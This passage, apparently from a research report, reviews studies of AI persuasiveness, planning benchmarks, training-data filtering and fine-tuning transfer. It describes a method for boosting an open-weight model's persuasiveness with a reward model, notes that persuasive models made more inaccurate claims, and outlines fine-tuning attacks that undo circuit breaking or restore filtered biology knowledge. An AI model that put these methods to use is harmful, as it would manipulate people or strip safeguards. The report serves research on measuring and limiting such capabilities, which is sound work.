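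Personalisation mattered less than people often fear. Putting participants' initial opinions and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuning models on conversations that included personal details, and giving such details to the reward model each added at most one point.

### Choosing among twelve replies

The reward model is a second AI model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The team made it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. At each turn of a new conversation:

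1. The first model writes at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment).
2. The reward model reads the conversation so far and predicts the change in belief that each candidate would produce.
3. The participant sees only the candidate with the highest prediction.

Suppose that the candidates' true effects follow a bell curve. The expected gain from one choice is then roughly

gain = r × s × m

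where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' effects and r is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's predictions. The last term, m, is how far the best of k random draws lies above the average. It is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, so writing eight more candidates increases the gain by only 15%. If the candidates are nearly identical, s is close to zero and even a perfect reward model can't help. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as a reason why commercial models gained less, since their replies may be more consistent.

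With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The paper's headline figure is an increase in persuasiveness of up to 51% from training. When results for the small and large Llama models were pooled, the reward model raised persuasiveness by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3, or 32%.

Supervised fine-tuning instead changes the weights of the model that generates the conversation. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations barely increased their persuasiveness. One possible reason is that some of those conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, so the models would learn little from imitating them. The reward model could also learn from conversations that failed.

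The more successful form of "persuasion training" did not change the persuader's weights. The original model could already have written every reply, so the gain came from elicitation. That gain would still be hard to get by luck, because a model that picked one of 12 candidates at random on each of seven turns would match all of the reward model's choices only about once in 36 million conversations.

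If a developer publishes the weights of a model that is unpersuasive by itself, someone else can still attach a reward model to make it more persuasive. They would need data on which conversations changed people's minds, but they wouldn't need to retrain the published model.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The team also extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and had a model with web search rate their accuracy. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

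| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model on Llama models | Up 2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Llama models | No clear change | Up 4.9 points |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | Up 3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |

The prompt to use facts also reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the combinations of model, training and prompt that the team expected to be most persuasive, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

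It doesn't follow that false claims persuade better than true ones. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points but did not increase its persuasiveness (−0.7 points, not significant). More likely, a model that makes many claims quickly runs out of well-supported ones. The result for supervised fine-tuning shows that training can improve accuracy without noticeably changing a model's persuasiveness.

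### Models against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and humans were across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance, but the models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

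Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their earlier conversations. Their average effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance, and the models stayed 4.1 points ahead.

The models were also better than humans at raising donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity. When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared for both.

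The most useful result for our developer is that the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the team limited the models to the debaters' message length and speed. Without those limits, the models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54.

### What the interventions changed

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the levers study's results to the amount of information in a conversation. Prompts that produced more factual claims were generally more persuasive, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variability in persuasive effects. The comparison with experts also supports this explanation. Limiting length and speed cut the average number of claims from about 37 to 12, and the analysis found no clear difference between models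 and humans after adjusting for the number of claims.

This explanation works well for prompts but less well for the reward model. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, that predicts a gain of about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. Each claim may add more when there are few of them, and a logarithmic curve based on the slowed-down models, starting from the levers study's average of 5.6 claims, raises the prediction to about 0.7 points. Most of the gain still seems to have come from something else, such as choosing better arguments or removing replies that drifted off topic.

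A general persuasiveness trait should affect what people do as well as what they say they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions. In the first experiment, the prompt to use information raised support for a petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it did no better at getting people to sign (12 points, compared with 13 for other prompts). In the second experiment, it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, and a combination of all the strategies was the most effective, at 23.7.

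These results fail the proportionality test described earlier. If the information prompt had acted on a trait behind both outcomes, it should have raised signing too. Hackenburg and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.05 between effects on support and effects on signing across 15 combinations of model and prompt. With so few points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so this is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. A failure for one prompt also doesn't rule out a trait that some kind of training could change.

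Propensity probably explains less of the gains in the levers study, since the team told every model to persuade. It may explain some, because a model told to persuade can still give a balanced answer, which a reward model would tend to reject.

To find out which of the three changed, the developer could test the treated and untreated systems on new topics, after plainly asking both to persuade:

| Held-out test | General trait | More information | Willingness |
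|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions, normal replies | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Political opinions, same number of claims from both | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Petitions and donations | Gain remains | Little or no gain | Gain disappears |

As in the debate example, the developer should also run the first test without asking either system to persuade, to check for a change in willingness. For the second test, telling a model how many words to write isn't enough. Models followed such instructions loosely in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who had to reset the word target each day to bring the average length down to the debaters' level.

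The gain quite possibly has more than one cause. If it shrinks by half when both systems make the same number of claims, information explains about half of it.

### Making a model less persuasive

The limit on length and speed also made the slowed-down models less persuasive, reducing their effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%. The limit didn't change the models' weights, so it would protect people only where the developer controls the system they use. Because it changed the length, the speed and the number of claims together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

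Teaching seems to get worse as well. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, as did their ratings of the arguments, while their enjoyment fell by only about six. This is a serious drawback for a developer whose model is supposed to explain things, but ratings are a poor measure of learning. In the same study, feeling well informed was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Some of what participants no longer "learned" may therefore have been false, and the developer would have to test what people knew afterwards.

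The petition experiments suggest that a developer could take a more selective approach by telling a model to explain but not to press people into plans and commitments. How much people felt they had learned correlated at 0.87 with effects on support but at −0.15 with effects on signing. Getting people to make a specific plan or agree to a series of growing commitments increased signing by about 21 points, compared with 16 for information. If the difference between strategies held up, the instruction would lower the pressure to act without making the model explain less. The reduction would be small, though, because information alone still persuaded many people to sign.

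Not prompting models to use facts and evidence would reduce shifts in opinion and, in the most persuasive models, make the remaining claims more accurate. Replacing conversations with single messages would reduce the shifts more. In the levers study, GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by about 9 points in conversation. Developers could hardly remove conversation from a chatbot, but they could from a product that only needs to send notices. Labeling messages as AI-generated is less promising, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that it did not make them less persuasive.

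A developer could also use a reward model to reduce persuasion, by choosing the reply with the lowest predicted effect on belief. Hackenburg and colleagues used theirs only to increase persuasion. The least persuasive of 12 replies might be the vaguest or rudest, so the developer would also need to score helpfulness and balance the two scores.

Many developers already train models to refuse some requests, which lowers persuasion scores by making the models less willing to persuade. In the comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues, models refused mostly manipulation tasks and rarely refused to make ordinary arguments, which is close to what a developer worried about fraud would want. But the paper also cites earlier work in which models often tried to persuade people on harmful topics that the models would have refused to help with directly.

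## Attempts to change planning ability

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal without breaking any constraints. It is easier to test than persuasion because a program can check whether a plan works. Organising a wedding takes planning, but the couple also need to know what caterers charge, remember which guests have replied, and persist in ringing venues. They could have a good plan and still fail at any of these. A test of planning alone would therefore supply all the facts, keep them in view, and be short enough that persistence hardly matters.

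Researchers who study the internal workings of models use "planning" differently. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a model plans if it already represents a word it will write later, and that representation shapes both the word and the text leading up to it. For example, it might represent a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. The paper finds that this kind of planning increases with model size in the Qwen-3 family, but it doesn't necessarily help a model schedule a week of deliveries.

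### How researchers test planning

Formal puzzles give the cleanest results. *PlanBench* (2022), a widely used benchmark, includes Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks into stacks. Researchers write such puzzles in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), specifying each action, the facts that must hold before it, and the facts it changes. Each set of rules is called a domain. A program can simulate any plan under those rules and check whether it reaches the goal.

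Constrained tasks such as travel planning are closer to everyday use. The model must produce an itinerary that fits a budget, opening hours and a family's preferences. Failures on these tasks are harder to interpret because the model may have planned well but misread a hotel price. Long agent tasks, such as repairing a large program, test knowledge, memory, persistence and planning together.

The best-known summary of performance on long tasks is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

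P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 92% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Opus 4.6 figure therefore appears to be the latest reliable one.

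A model's horizon can lengthen without its planning getting better. Suppose every step of a task has to succeed and a model gets 1% of steps wrong. It will complete 69-step tasks about half the time. If its error rate falls to 0.5%, it will complete 138-step tasks about half the time. Its horizon doubles even if it plans exactly as before. Better knowledge of programming would also lengthen the horizon.

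### Whether planning has its own factor

No published factor analysis appears to have separated planning from general reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzed 156 models and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance and on which all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76. A planning factor could have appeared only if several of those benchmarks had tested planning.

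Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for separate abilities within planning. They gave 11 open models 1,040 questions about PDDL puzzles, and had the models answer directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or with files for notes. They propose two abilities. "Operational reasoning" means working out which actions are possible and what each would change. "Structural enumeration" means working out which situations can ever arise and which facts every successful plan must make true. The chance of a right answer is a product:

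P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

This extends the item-response formula to two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, each with its own difficulty b. As in process overlap theory, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in the other.

The statistical evidence for two abilities is modest. Adding the second raises the geometric mean probability of held-out answers only from about 70% to 72%. AIC and a similar measure, BIC, also favour two abilities, but the published BIC values correspond to a sample size of nine. If the sample size were instead the number of combinations of model and condition, roughly 30, BIC would clearly favour one ability. All the questions concern planning, so the analysis also can't show whether operational reasoning is anything more than general reasoning.

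The developer's first premise is therefore as weak for planning as it is for persuasiveness. Experiments can still show whether a gain on one planning test carries over to others.

### One puzzle under two sets of names

Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

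Starting with either half of the goal wastes effort. If the hand puts B on C straight away, A is trapped at the bottom. If it clears C out of the way and then puts A on B, it has to take A off again to move B. The shortest plan has six steps:

| Step | Ordinary names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
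| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) used this kind of renaming. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", "on the table" became "planet" and "hand empty" became "harmony". Under the ordinary rule, the hand can pick up B if B is clear, B is on the table and the hand is empty. With the remaining names replaced in the same style, you can attack B if "province B", "planet B" and "harmony" are all true. Attacking B makes those three facts false and makes "pain B" true, which means that the hand holds B.

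In both versions, an action turns a situation s into

s′ = (s − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

and every situation in one version matches exactly one in the other. A classical planner, a program that searches through possible sequences of actions, finds the two equally hard.

Suppose training raises a model's success rate from 30% to 80% on ordinary puzzles but leaves it at 10% on renamed ones. A better general ability to plan should have raised both rates, because the two kinds of puzzle require the same choices. More probably, the training taught the model what people usually do with blocks. The ordinary puzzles would then have lost measurement invariance, since the same score would indicate less planning ability than before.

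The comparison can also miss an improvement in planning, because a model that plans better might still fail the renamed puzzles if it struggles to keep track of the strange words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) suggests checking for this by giving the model a translation back into ordinary terms. If the model can combine reasoning steps, most of the gap should close.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured the effect of names by replacing more and more of the words for facts in Blocksworld. Valid plans fell from 67.5% with no replacements to 40.0% after they replaced all of these words. The model proposed more actions that were malformed or impossible. It still attempted every problem at every stage, so unwillingness doesn't explain the fall.

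### Why "language models can't plan" is out of date

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld puzzles. It solved one when the puzzles used misleading names and none when they used random names. *PlanBench* interpreted similar results as a sign of pattern matching rather than reasoning, a fair reading at the time. The puzzles were small, with at most five blocks, and the classical planner Fast Downward later solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

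Results from OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, weakened that case. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that the model solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, gave the models no tools, and checked every plan with a validator:

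| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 solved 185 more ordinary tasks than GPT-4.1 and 152 more renamed ones, so most of the gain remained when the names were changed. This is evidence of a real improvement in planning, though the improvement might equally be in general reasoning. As with the two versions of GPT-4o, a developer can't tell from the comparison which change to the model produced the gain.

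Memory could still play a part, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains, such as Sokoban, from their structure alone. But after renaming, it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it never recognised (134, down from 141). If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been far larger in the second group.

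Classical planners still use much less compute than language models and have an advantage in finding the shortest plan, but they sometimes solve far fewer problems. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems in a set chosen to be hard for classical planners, while two such planners with a five-minute limit solved 22 and 13.

### Fine-tuning on plans

Fine-tuning can produce high scores that don't transfer at all. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, built a set of 40,000 problems with correct plans from ten domains, and used 80% of it to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then tested it on 1,000 new problems from the same domains and 500 from two domains it hadn't seen. They also trained versions with random names, with a shorter way of writing plans, and with reinforcement learning:

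| Training | Valid plans, trained domains | Valid plans, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plans | 82.9% | 0% |
| Random names | 71.4% | 0% |
| Shorter format | 72.2% | 0% |
| Shorter format, then reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 0% |

The second row shows that a model can learn to solve familiar kinds of puzzle without meaningful names. Because the team used random names in training as well as testing, it doesn't show that skill with ordinary names carried over to random ones.

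When the model failed in the unseen domains, it still wrote mostly legal actions, but it went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. So it could follow an unfamiliar puzzle's rules without being able to plan a solution.

The shorter format removed only step numbers, brackets and an end marker, which a program restored before checking the plans. The Blocksworld score still fell from 90% to 4%. This looks like extreme sensitivity to format, but some of the drop may be chance. The team ran each version only once, and during ordinary training the score went from 96% after one pass through the data to 50% after two and 90% after three.

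Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, got better results by training models to explain their plans. The models first learned from correct and incorrect plans with explanations of why each action was or wasn't valid. They then wrote out the situation before and after every action, and a validator pointed out any mistakes, which became material for more training. The final test used 100 problems from each domain and gave no feedback:

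| Llama-3-8B | Before training | Explanations only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28% | 78% | 94% |
| Blocksworld, renamed | 1% | 32% | 64% |
| Logistics (deliveries by truck and plane) | 11% | 23% | 79% |

The gain did not vanish when the names changed. Specific feedback also helped most on the renamed puzzles, where models that were told only whether each action was valid reached 49%.

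The rise from 1% to 64% is good evidence of a broad planning skill if the models weren't trained on renamed Blocksworld. If they were, the result is more comparable to the 82.9% that Belcamino and colleagues found in familiar domains. The main text describes the test domains as unseen but doesn't list the training domains. The larger model and the explanations could also account for the difference between the two studies.

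### Reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on plans rewards a model for copying one particular solution. Reinforcement learning can reward any plan that works. Belcamino and colleagues had the model write several plans for each problem, and a validator scored each plan:

- 1 for a valid plan that reached the goal;
- 0.1 for a valid sequence of actions that stopped short of it;
- −0.1 for an attempt at an impossible action;
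- 0 for anything else, such as a syntax error.

After one pass of ordinary fine-tuning, 51.9% of the model's plans were valid. Reinforcement learning raised this to 78.1%, while two more passes of fine-tuning in the same format raised it to 72.2%. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the one with longer fine-tuning on a satellite-scheduling domain (34% versus 16%) but much lower on a parking domain (14% versus 62%). An improvement in a single planning ability should not have made parking so much worse, and success in the unseen domains stayed at zero.

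Longer problems in familiar domains are an easier test. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024), the training plans had 3 to 16 actions and the long test plans had 17 to 32. The team rewarded the model for the longest unbroken run of actions that matched a reference plan. This raised the share of valid plans on the longer problems by 7%, and the share in which every action was possible by 9%. Some of the skill therefore extended to plans longer than those in the training data, though fine-tuning on plans alone did poorly at those lengths.

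These experiments used little training by current standards. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. If so, training on many kinds of problem may improve planning more broadly than training on a few puzzles. To test this, a developer would have to train two copies of one model with the same amount of reinforcement learning, one on varied reasoning problems and the other on planning puzzles alone, and then compare them in domains that neither was trained on.

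### More computation at answer time

A developer can also let a finished model reason for longer, without further training. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues had the same models reason step by step, estimated operational reasoning rose by 1.81 units and structural enumeration fell by 0.39. Larger models showed a similar pattern, with a strong rise in operational reasoning and almost none in structural enumeration.

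The raw scores are less lopsided. Average accuracy was about 29% on questions about whether a situation could ever arise, but the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 57% when it reasoned first. The team's formula can count such a gain as an improvement in operational reasoning, because every question draws on both abilities. The results therefore show that longer reasoning helps with some planning questions more than others, but not that enumeration never improves.

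Question format also affected accuracy. On the hardest kind of question, which asks for an action that can never become possible, accuracy was 63% with yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%, and 3% when models had to find the answer themselves.

Longer reasoning also seems to help with unfamiliar names. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused its success, since models also tend to reason longer on harder problems. A better test would run the same model on the same tasks with several different token limits.

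Shortening a model's reasoning to limit its planning would probably also weaken some of its other abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ADeLe, found that models that reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and even social understanding, while knowledge depended mostly on model size.

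### An external planner or checker

Developers can also hand the search for a plan to another program, which changes the system without changing the model's weights. The model must then describe the problem correctly, which can also be difficult. Huang, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write a program to list every situation that could arise in a puzzle. Accuracy on whether a given situation could arise fell from 57% with ordinary reasoning to 35%, mostly because the model made mistakes translating the puzzle into code. The system correctly answered all 325 of the 1,040 questions for which the program's list was correct.

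The team also supplied a correct list in the prompt, which raised accuracy from 57% to 70%. A misleading list of the same length lowered accuracy. The model could clearly use the information, but it did not have to produce the list itself. Even a correct list did not improve accuracy on questions about which facts every plan must make true (54% without it and 52% with it).

When it works well, a system that combines a model with outside programs can transfer to new domains much better than a fine-tuned model. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) trains a model to choose among 21 agents that help produce and repair a formal plan, and uses outside programs for planning and checking. To test transfer, the paper retrained the model on seven of 11 domains and held out the other four. Success rates in the held-out domains were within about 5 percentage points of those in the trained domains on puzzles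 like PlanBench's, and within about 8 points on other classical puzzles. The largest drops were on renamed puzzles.

The contrast with the fall from 82.9% to zero makes sense because a classical planner searches the same way in every domain. Disconnecting the planner removes the gain, but anyone who downloads the model's weights can connect a free planner.

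## Whether one capability can be changed without the others

The fourth premise of the developer's argument is that some available action changes the trait selectively. An action can be too broad, like training with less computation, which would lower persuasiveness along with mathematics and coding. It can also be too narrow. After fine-tuning on plans, a small model solved most puzzles in ten familiar domains but none in two new ones. A selective action on persuasiveness would change how well the model shifts opinions, debates and solicits donations, while leaving its other capabilities unchanged.

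### Removing a subject from the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a subject by removing documents that teach it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, varying only the data. A keyword filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those classified as harmless. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model had the same amount of training.

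The target test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on virology, laboratory methods and related topics. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a cloze version, which doesn't list the options. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the cloze version. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but by a smaller margin. The team saw no decline on 53 non-biology subjects from MMLU or on tests of common sense and reading.

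Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data instead, and compared deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them. After either kind of filtering, their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams. Scores on biology, other sciences and non-science subjects did not noticeably fall. However, the models became somewhat worse at predicting the text of biology papers, which is a more sensitive measure than exam scores. For the same loss of medical knowledge, hiding words and phrases damaged biology knowledge less than deleting documents did.

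Filtering also had more effect on larger models. After word-level filtering, the largest model predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents instead gave a figure of about one-thirtieth. The one seven-thousandth figure is probably a rough estimate, because Rathi and Radford must have extended the trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one they trained. Their largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as their smallest, since computation grows with the square of model size when training text increases in proportion.

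Filtering requires a separate training run for every combination of subjects a developer wants to offer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get a similar result from one run by adding a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Text on that subject always updates its module and only sometimes updates the rest of the network. Switching off a module removes most of what the model learned about its subject. They measure the result with a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the same text equally well.

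In a test on children's stories, the ratio for a topic the model kept was 0.99 with either method. For stories about deadlines, which it was supposed to lose, the ratio was 0.65 with filtered data and 0.61 with the module switched off. So a model that had never read a story about a deadline predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training. Predicting them evidently takes mostly the same skill as predicting any other story, and removing a topic leaves that skill intact. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters trained on more realistic data, the gap widened with size on removed subjects but stayed small on retained ones.

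*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also uses a method that stores a subject in parameters the developer can later erase. The model still loses some general or biology-related knowledge, but the paper reports that for any given loss of such knowledge, the method removes more of the target subject than filtering does.

### How long the removal lasts

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to teach it a subject that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models given other protections after training.

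One of those other protections was circuit breaking, a form of unlearning, or suppressing knowledge a model already has. It trains small add-ons to a finished network so that hazardous text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering on ordinary tests, but it quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. Fine-tuning on the same articles had no effect on the filtered models. Circuit breaking had apparently blocked access to the knowledge without removing it.

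Even the longest attack on the filtered models took little compute. It ran for about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used in the original training. Roland and colleagues expect a more determined attacker to recover part of the capability from any filtered model.

A developer can make relearning harder still. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained only on filtered text. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were meant to keep predicting well, although larger models had a better trade-off.

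### Whether filtering removes knowledge or a trait

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, so they could still read a technical passage and use the information in it. The filter had removed facts, which a search tool could supply again.

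The test doesn't show that all of the models' skill in biology survived. The team designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so they test reading more than scientific judgement. A model that was never trained on virology might still be bad at spotting a flaw in an experiment, even when given the paper.

Circuit breaking also impaired the models when the abstract was available. A developer who looked only at WMDP-Bio would have seen similar scores for filtering and circuit breaking, and missed that the filtered model could use hazardous information it found online while the circuit-broken model could not. Neither method, nor the two combined, withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

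Another of the team's experiments shows that a score can reflect knowledge only loosely. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to further suppress the models' knowledge of the subject, but scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

A subject can still appear as a trait in a table of models' benchmark scores. If half the developers had filtered biology text out of their training data, scores on all the biology tests would rise and fall together across models, and a factor analysis would find a biology factor. That factor would have a common cause, the missing text, and a developer could change it without affecting much else.

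Persuasiveness is harder to filter out of training data than a subject is, because people persuade one another in many kinds of text, including novels, advertisements, court transcripts and letters, and no list of keywords can pick these out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Models in the political experiments persuaded people largely with factual claims, so a filter that removed the material they relied on would have to remove a great deal of ordinary knowledge, which a search tool could then restore.

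### Whether training in mathematics helps elsewhere

Fine-tuning changes a model after it has already learned most subjects. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset each and tested every copy on all the datasets. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and 10,000 examples per dataset. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

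| Fine-tuned on | Word problems (GSM8K) | Large-number arithmetic (Goat) | Code (Magicoder) | Shop reviews (Flipkart) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 63.6 | 51.5 |
| Mathematical word problems | 45.0 | 5.4 | 20.5 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| Large-number arithmetic | 13.4 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 53.0 |
| Code | 19.2 | 8.5 | 29.4 | 70.9 | 51.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 9.3 | 6.0 | 20.6 | 5.9 | 53.5 |
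| Shop reviews | 14.6 | 6.0 | 21.8 | 92.7 | 77.2 |

Training on word problems more than quadrupled the word-problem score but improved no other score in the table, not even the one for arithmetic on large numbers. If a general mathematical ability had improved, both mathematics scores should have risen.

Training on code nearly doubled the score on word problems, a bigger gain than training on arithmetic produced. Training on word problems lowered the code score by about one point, so Krishna and colleagues describe the transfer between code and mathematics as asymmetric. With 2,000 test questions, a one-point difference could easily be chance, so the safer conclusion is that mathematics training did not improve the code score. Krishna and colleagues also cite work in which training on code made mathematical reasoning worse, so the benefit of code training for mathematics may depend on the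 data and the model.

Some of the gains probably came from elicitation. Models do better on word problems when they write out their steps. Answers in the code dataset are about as long as worked solutions, while those in the arithmetic dataset are short, and Krishna and colleagues found that models kept to the answer lengths they were trained on when given new tasks. They also tested Llama 3.2 1B, a model a third of the size, with two or three worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. It scored 14% on word problems, 91% on shop reviews and 75% on film reviews. The larger model trained on shop reviews scored 15% on word problems and 77% on film reviews, so its gains on these untrained tasks were about as large as a few examples could have produced.

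The losses can be just as superficial. The copy trained on sentence pairs fell to 5.9% on shop reviews, far below chance. About 81% of those reviews are positive, 14% negative and 5% neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would score about 5%. "Neutral" is also one of the three answers in the sentence-pair dataset, so the copy had probably learned to overuse that label. Its score on film reviews, where "neutral" isn't an option, was slightly higher than before training.

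Krishna and colleagues also look for hidden traits in their results by applying principal component analysis to a table of 11 models and 10 tests. They name the first four components reasoning, sentiment classification, language understanding and arithmetic. These components account for about 75% of the variance, which is weak support for four traits because the first four components of a same-sized table of random numbers would typically account for about 80%.

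All of this evidence comes from one small model, but the brief fine-tuning on instructions also barely changed scores on most of the other benchmarks. Brief fine-tuning seems able to change one skill, or the way a model presents its answers, without much improving or harming its broader abilities. Longer training on varied problems may well transfer to more skills, as it may have done for planning.

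### Giving a model a personality

A prompt can change many behaviours at once. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores with and without each of several personality descriptions. They based the descriptions on the Big Five, the personality dimensions that psychologists use most: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The prompt for low conscientiousness has the model describe itself as extremely messy, lazy, negligent and careless, among other things.

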